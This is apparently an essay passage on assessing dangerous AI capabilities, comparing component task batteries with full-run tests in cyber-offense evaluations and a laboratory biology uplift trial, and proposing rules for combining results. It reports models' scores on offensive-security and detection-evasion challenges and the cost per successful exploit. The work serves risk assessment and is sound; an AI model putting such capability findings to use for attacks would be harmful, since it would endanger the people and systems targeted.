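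The model doesn't distinguish component tasks from full runs, but a saturated battery resembles tests that stop at level 6. A harder range or a set of harder component tasks could cover the levels above that, as long as it is ready before AI models reach them. The model also leaves out false alarms and the harm that dangerous AI models cause, so it can be used to estimate how late a warning might be, but not whether an earlier one would be worth the money.

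Bova and colleagues list another obstacle that money doesn't remove. Under a tight deadline, a developer may dismiss a first warning as a false alarm and spend its remaining effort justifying that decision. A full run can easily supply the justification, because it misses capable models more often than the battery does. In the invented example, a model with a 30% initial chance of being capable still has a 24% chance after it passes the battery and fails the full run. That is more than twice the cut-off for adding safeguards. A developer who writes down the 24% figure before the run will find it harder to treat the failure as permission to release the model.

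## What follows when the two designs disagree?

A battery and a full run can give different results just because the testers scored them differently. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved all 22 separate challenges at least once but averaged 28% on complete scenarios. It solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once, so on the same measure the results were 100% and 64%. Assessors should also check that both tests used the same model version, safeguards and kind of user.

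The next step is to work out the full-run success rate that the component scores imply. If a pathway has five steps and the model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it should finish about 59% of full runs (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), assuming independent steps and no second tries. Two completions in five runs would be unsurprising at that rate, but zero would need an explanation because it would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

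### Strong components, failed full run

If a real gap remains, the assessor can change one thing at a time and test again.

| Possible cause | Further test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Repeat the run unchanged | Success rises to about the predicted rate |
| Under-elicitation | Raise the computing budget or improve the tools | Success rises with the budget or tools |
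| Poor use by people | Have a skilled user question the same model and pass on its answers | Participants do much better |
| Contaminated components | Write new tasks of equal difficulty | The component score falls |
| Missing integration | Test sequences of two or three steps | The model can do each step from a prepared start, but not from its own earlier work |
| Stand-in harder than reality | Have people who can do the real work try the simulation | They fail too |

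These tests don't separate the causes perfectly. For example, a bigger budget gives a model more chances to fix its mistakes, so it can also make up for poor integration.

Irregular defines three levels for its scenario benchmark: a single task, a path (one branch of a possible attack) and a campaign (a whole attack with several possible paths). Comparing results across these levels helps to locate an integration problem. A model that passes the tasks but fails the paths probably has trouble joining steps. If it passes the paths but fails the campaigns, it more likely has trouble choosing a route or coping with uncertainty. Irregular also records how a run went wrong, such as by a bad choice of branch, but says that its measurement of errors that build up over a long run is coarse.

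Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate tasks and completed none of the scenarios. Irregular took this as a sign that the model couldn't reliably chain techniques together. That is a reasonable guess, but too small a budget could produce the same scores.

The test that takes the least work should usually come first. On a cyber range, that may be repeating the run, while after a laboratory trial it is reading the participants' notebooks and conversations.

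### Weak components, successful full run

| Possible cause | Further test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Another route | Read the record of the run and test the steps the model actually took | The model does well on those steps, and real targets offer the same route |
| Unnecessary component | Change the simulation so that nobody can succeed without the skill | Success falls sharply |
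| Planted or accidental shortcut | Remove the shortcut and run again | Success falls, and real targets don't offer that route |
| Stand-in easier than reality | Add a missing obstacle, such as active defenders | Success falls |

Blocking the route a model took can't show whether that route was a legitimate alternative or a shortcut, because the model's success rate may fall in both cases. Someone has to judge whether real targets offer that route. Testing on real products, as Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes, avoids much of this problem, because any weakness the model finds is genuine unless the testers created it by changing the settings.

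The component score may also be too low because of refusals or a faulty task, so the assessor should retest the component as well.

### Diagnosing the Active Site gap

In 2025, AI models helped novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with work in Active Site's laboratory. The need to combine tasks explains little of this difference, because the models gave only a small benefit even on the separate laboratory tasks.

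The small number of successes makes the size of the benefit uncertain, but it can't explain why the large gain that most forecasters expected didn't appear.

Bad advice and poor prompts are the best-supported explanations for the gap between the two designs' results, based on the notebooks and conversations that Rodriguez and colleagues examined. How much of the gap these two factors explain is still conjecture.

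One finding seems to count against the explanation that participants used the models poorly. Neither heavier users nor people who uploaded more pictures were significantly more successful (for pictures, odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). But Hong and colleagues ran this analysis only on cell culture, where participants got step-by-step instructions from the models. Too few people succeeded at cloning to repeat the analysis, so better use of the models could still have mattered there.

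Benchmark contamination is conjecture, and so is the idea that the trial was harder than reality. Hong and colleagues say the cloning task, at least, was simpler than real cloning.

A future trial could separate these causes by adding two groups. One would get correct written instructions for the same harmless tasks, and the other would get answers that a specialist had obtained from the model. If neither group did better than people with only the internet, the main obstacle would probably be hands-on skill. If only the group with correct instructions did better, the problem would be the model's advice. If both did better, the novices had probably been asking the model the wrong questions.

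### Diagnosing the flat evasion score

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on complete scenarios but scored almost the same on evading detection, 52% against 51%. A one-point difference between models means very little, because Sol's scores differed by more than that between reports. In its earlier report, Irregular gave Sol 56% for evasion, and Sol's other two component scores were also four to six points higher.

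The average also seems to hide a change in which kinds of evasion the models are good at. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. Since Astra averaged 100% in the other two areas, both challenges it never solved must have been about evasion. Sol had solved all 22 at least once in the earlier tests. If the challenges were the same, Astra was worse than Sol at some kinds of evasion and better at others, possibly the ones the scenarios require.

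It is plausible that the scenarios simply require less evasion, but this is still conjecture because Irregular's description of them doesn't specify whether detection ends a run. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* explains that Irregular designed the scenarios to measure each skill in the context of a realistic operation. Either publishing the evasion results from inside the scenarios or rerunning the scenarios with a rule that detection means failure would settle much of the question.

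Some indirect evidence supports better integration. Irregular had found that Sol did worse when a task required sustained coherence or quick decisions, and that it had clear limits in orchestrating an attack. Improving in these areas would raise scenario scores without raising evasion scores. Path-level results for both models would allow a direct test of this explanation. Nothing published suggests that Astra used an accidental shortcut.

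### How far should the Active Site result lower estimates of risk?

Righetti writes in the post for METR that the result led several people to revise their risk estimates "somewhat downwards". Righetti thinks the result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, even though the trial may have underestimated what the models could do outside it.

The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed reacted similarly. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters lowered their estimates of what novices could do in the laboratory much more.

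Some critics object that help to experts matters more than help to novices. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they can benefit from a model long before novices can. If regulators wait for a trial in which novices succeed, experts may already have had dangerous help for years. The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts.

Both arguments depend on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every expert and the same share of each group wants to cause an outbreak. If a novice who tries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and an expert has a 1 in 100 chance, the two groups contribute equally to the risk. A model that doubles the experts' chance but doesn't help novices would then raise the total risk by 50%, yet a trial of novices would show no effect. If the novices' chance is instead 1 in 10,000, the same model would raise the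 total risk by only about 9%.

Righetti accepts that the trial directly covers only one threat model, but considers it informative about many others because benchmark scores are highly correlated across fields. This is a weak answer to the critics, because the dispute is about whether different people get the same benefit from a model, and the correlation shows only that a model good at one subject tends to be good at others. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that expertise may explain why AI systems have helped trained researchers in other studies.

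The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial, advised caution about negative results from simulations in a report on capability assessments published before the trial began. It said that a model might still be dangerous in a slightly different scenario, or that a larger sample might reveal an effect that noise had hidden. But it also said that a simulation can show that risk is low even when a model does well on narrow tasks. Both statements can be true if the simulation is large enough to detect the effect that matters. Active Site's trial was large enough to detect the increase its organisers expected, but not a doubling of a small chance. Lowering the estimate "somewhat" therefore seems right for novices, but the result should hardly change the estimate for experts.

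CSIS recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states. Righetti wants work on expert trials to begin now, although experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Experts also vary greatly in ability, but researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without it, in random order.

### From scores to capability levels

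Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes a way to reduce many scores to one level for each skill. Testers group tasks by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. They choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's level is the difficulty at which its curve crosses that rate.

Irregular's FrontierCyber results show how much depends on the chosen rate. From Easy to Elite, Sol's success rates were 14%, 15%, 17% and zero, and Astra's were 63%, 30%, 39% and zero. Taking the highest tier at which each model reaches the chosen rate gives these levels:

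| Chosen success rate | Sol's level | Astra's level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hard | Hard |
| 20% | Below Easy | Hard |
| 35% | Below Easy | Hard, although Astra misses the rate on Medium |
| 50% | Below Easy | Easy |

At a 10% threshold, the two models get the same level even though Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges. At 35%, Astra's curve crosses the threshold three times. Irregular expects success to fall steadily as difficulty rises, which would produce only one crossing, so testers need to correct the difficulty ratings or agree on which crossing counts.

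A 10% cut-off can also miss an affordable attack. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model solved one cryptographic challenge in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. A challenge that involved moving through a network had a 4.2% success rate and cost $965 per success. Many criminals could afford these amounts if they could keep trying without getting caught.

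Irregular then compares the levels with the threat model, which may list several sets of requirements. An AI model poses the risk if it meets every requirement in at least one set. For an autonomous attack on a large company, skill at writing deceptive emails is irrelevant by itself but matters much more if the AI model can also exploit flaws and move through a network.

### Three rules for combining evidence

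Suppose experts judge that, to steal from a company's network, a model must reach either the Hard level in exploitation and Medium in evasion, or Elite in exploitation alone. The model being tested reaches Hard in exploitation but only Easy in evasion, so it meets neither requirement. It then completes three of ten full runs on a network without defenders and none of five on a network with defenders.

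**The most alarming result decides.** Under this rule, the three successes are enough to classify the model as dangerous. They also show that the experts missed a set of requirements, since Hard exploitation is enough when nobody is watching. The rule is suitable when missing a danger would be disastrous, but it makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless model has a 40% chance of triggering at least one. The rule also gives developers an incentive to run fewer tests, since that lowers the chance of a false alarm. Irregular's sets reduce false alarms by requiring a combination of skills, as long as the experts haven't left out a set.

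**One rule is to rely on the most realistic test.** Here that is the network with defenders, so the model would count as safe. That could be falsely reassuring, because if defenders made no difference and the true success rate was still 30%, the model would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. A test can also be realistic for one kind of attacker and irrelevant to another. Righetti says that trials may be "first among equals" but shouldn't be the only basis for a risk assessment.

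**All results are combined into one estimate.** An assessor could start with a probability that the model is dangerous and adjust it after each test. This uses all the evidence and allows for weak results, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the starting probability is 10% and each of two tests multiplies the odds by five. The probability rises to 74% if the tests are independent, but it should rise only to 36% if the second test just repeats the first.

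A single estimate can also look more precise than it is. The Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of possible attackers, their intentions and chances of success, but notes that no agreed method exists. Before Parry and colleagues' forecasters knew the Active Site result, the middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

The single estimate seems the best general rule, provided that the assessor shows how much each result changed it and doesn't let averaging hide a genuine success. In the invented case, the model can rob an undefended network, whatever happened in the other runs. It is still unclear whether it can rob a defended one. If its true success rate there were 30%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 17% in the runs so far and about 3% after five more. Five more failures would therefore be reasonable evidence that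 the defenders make a difference.
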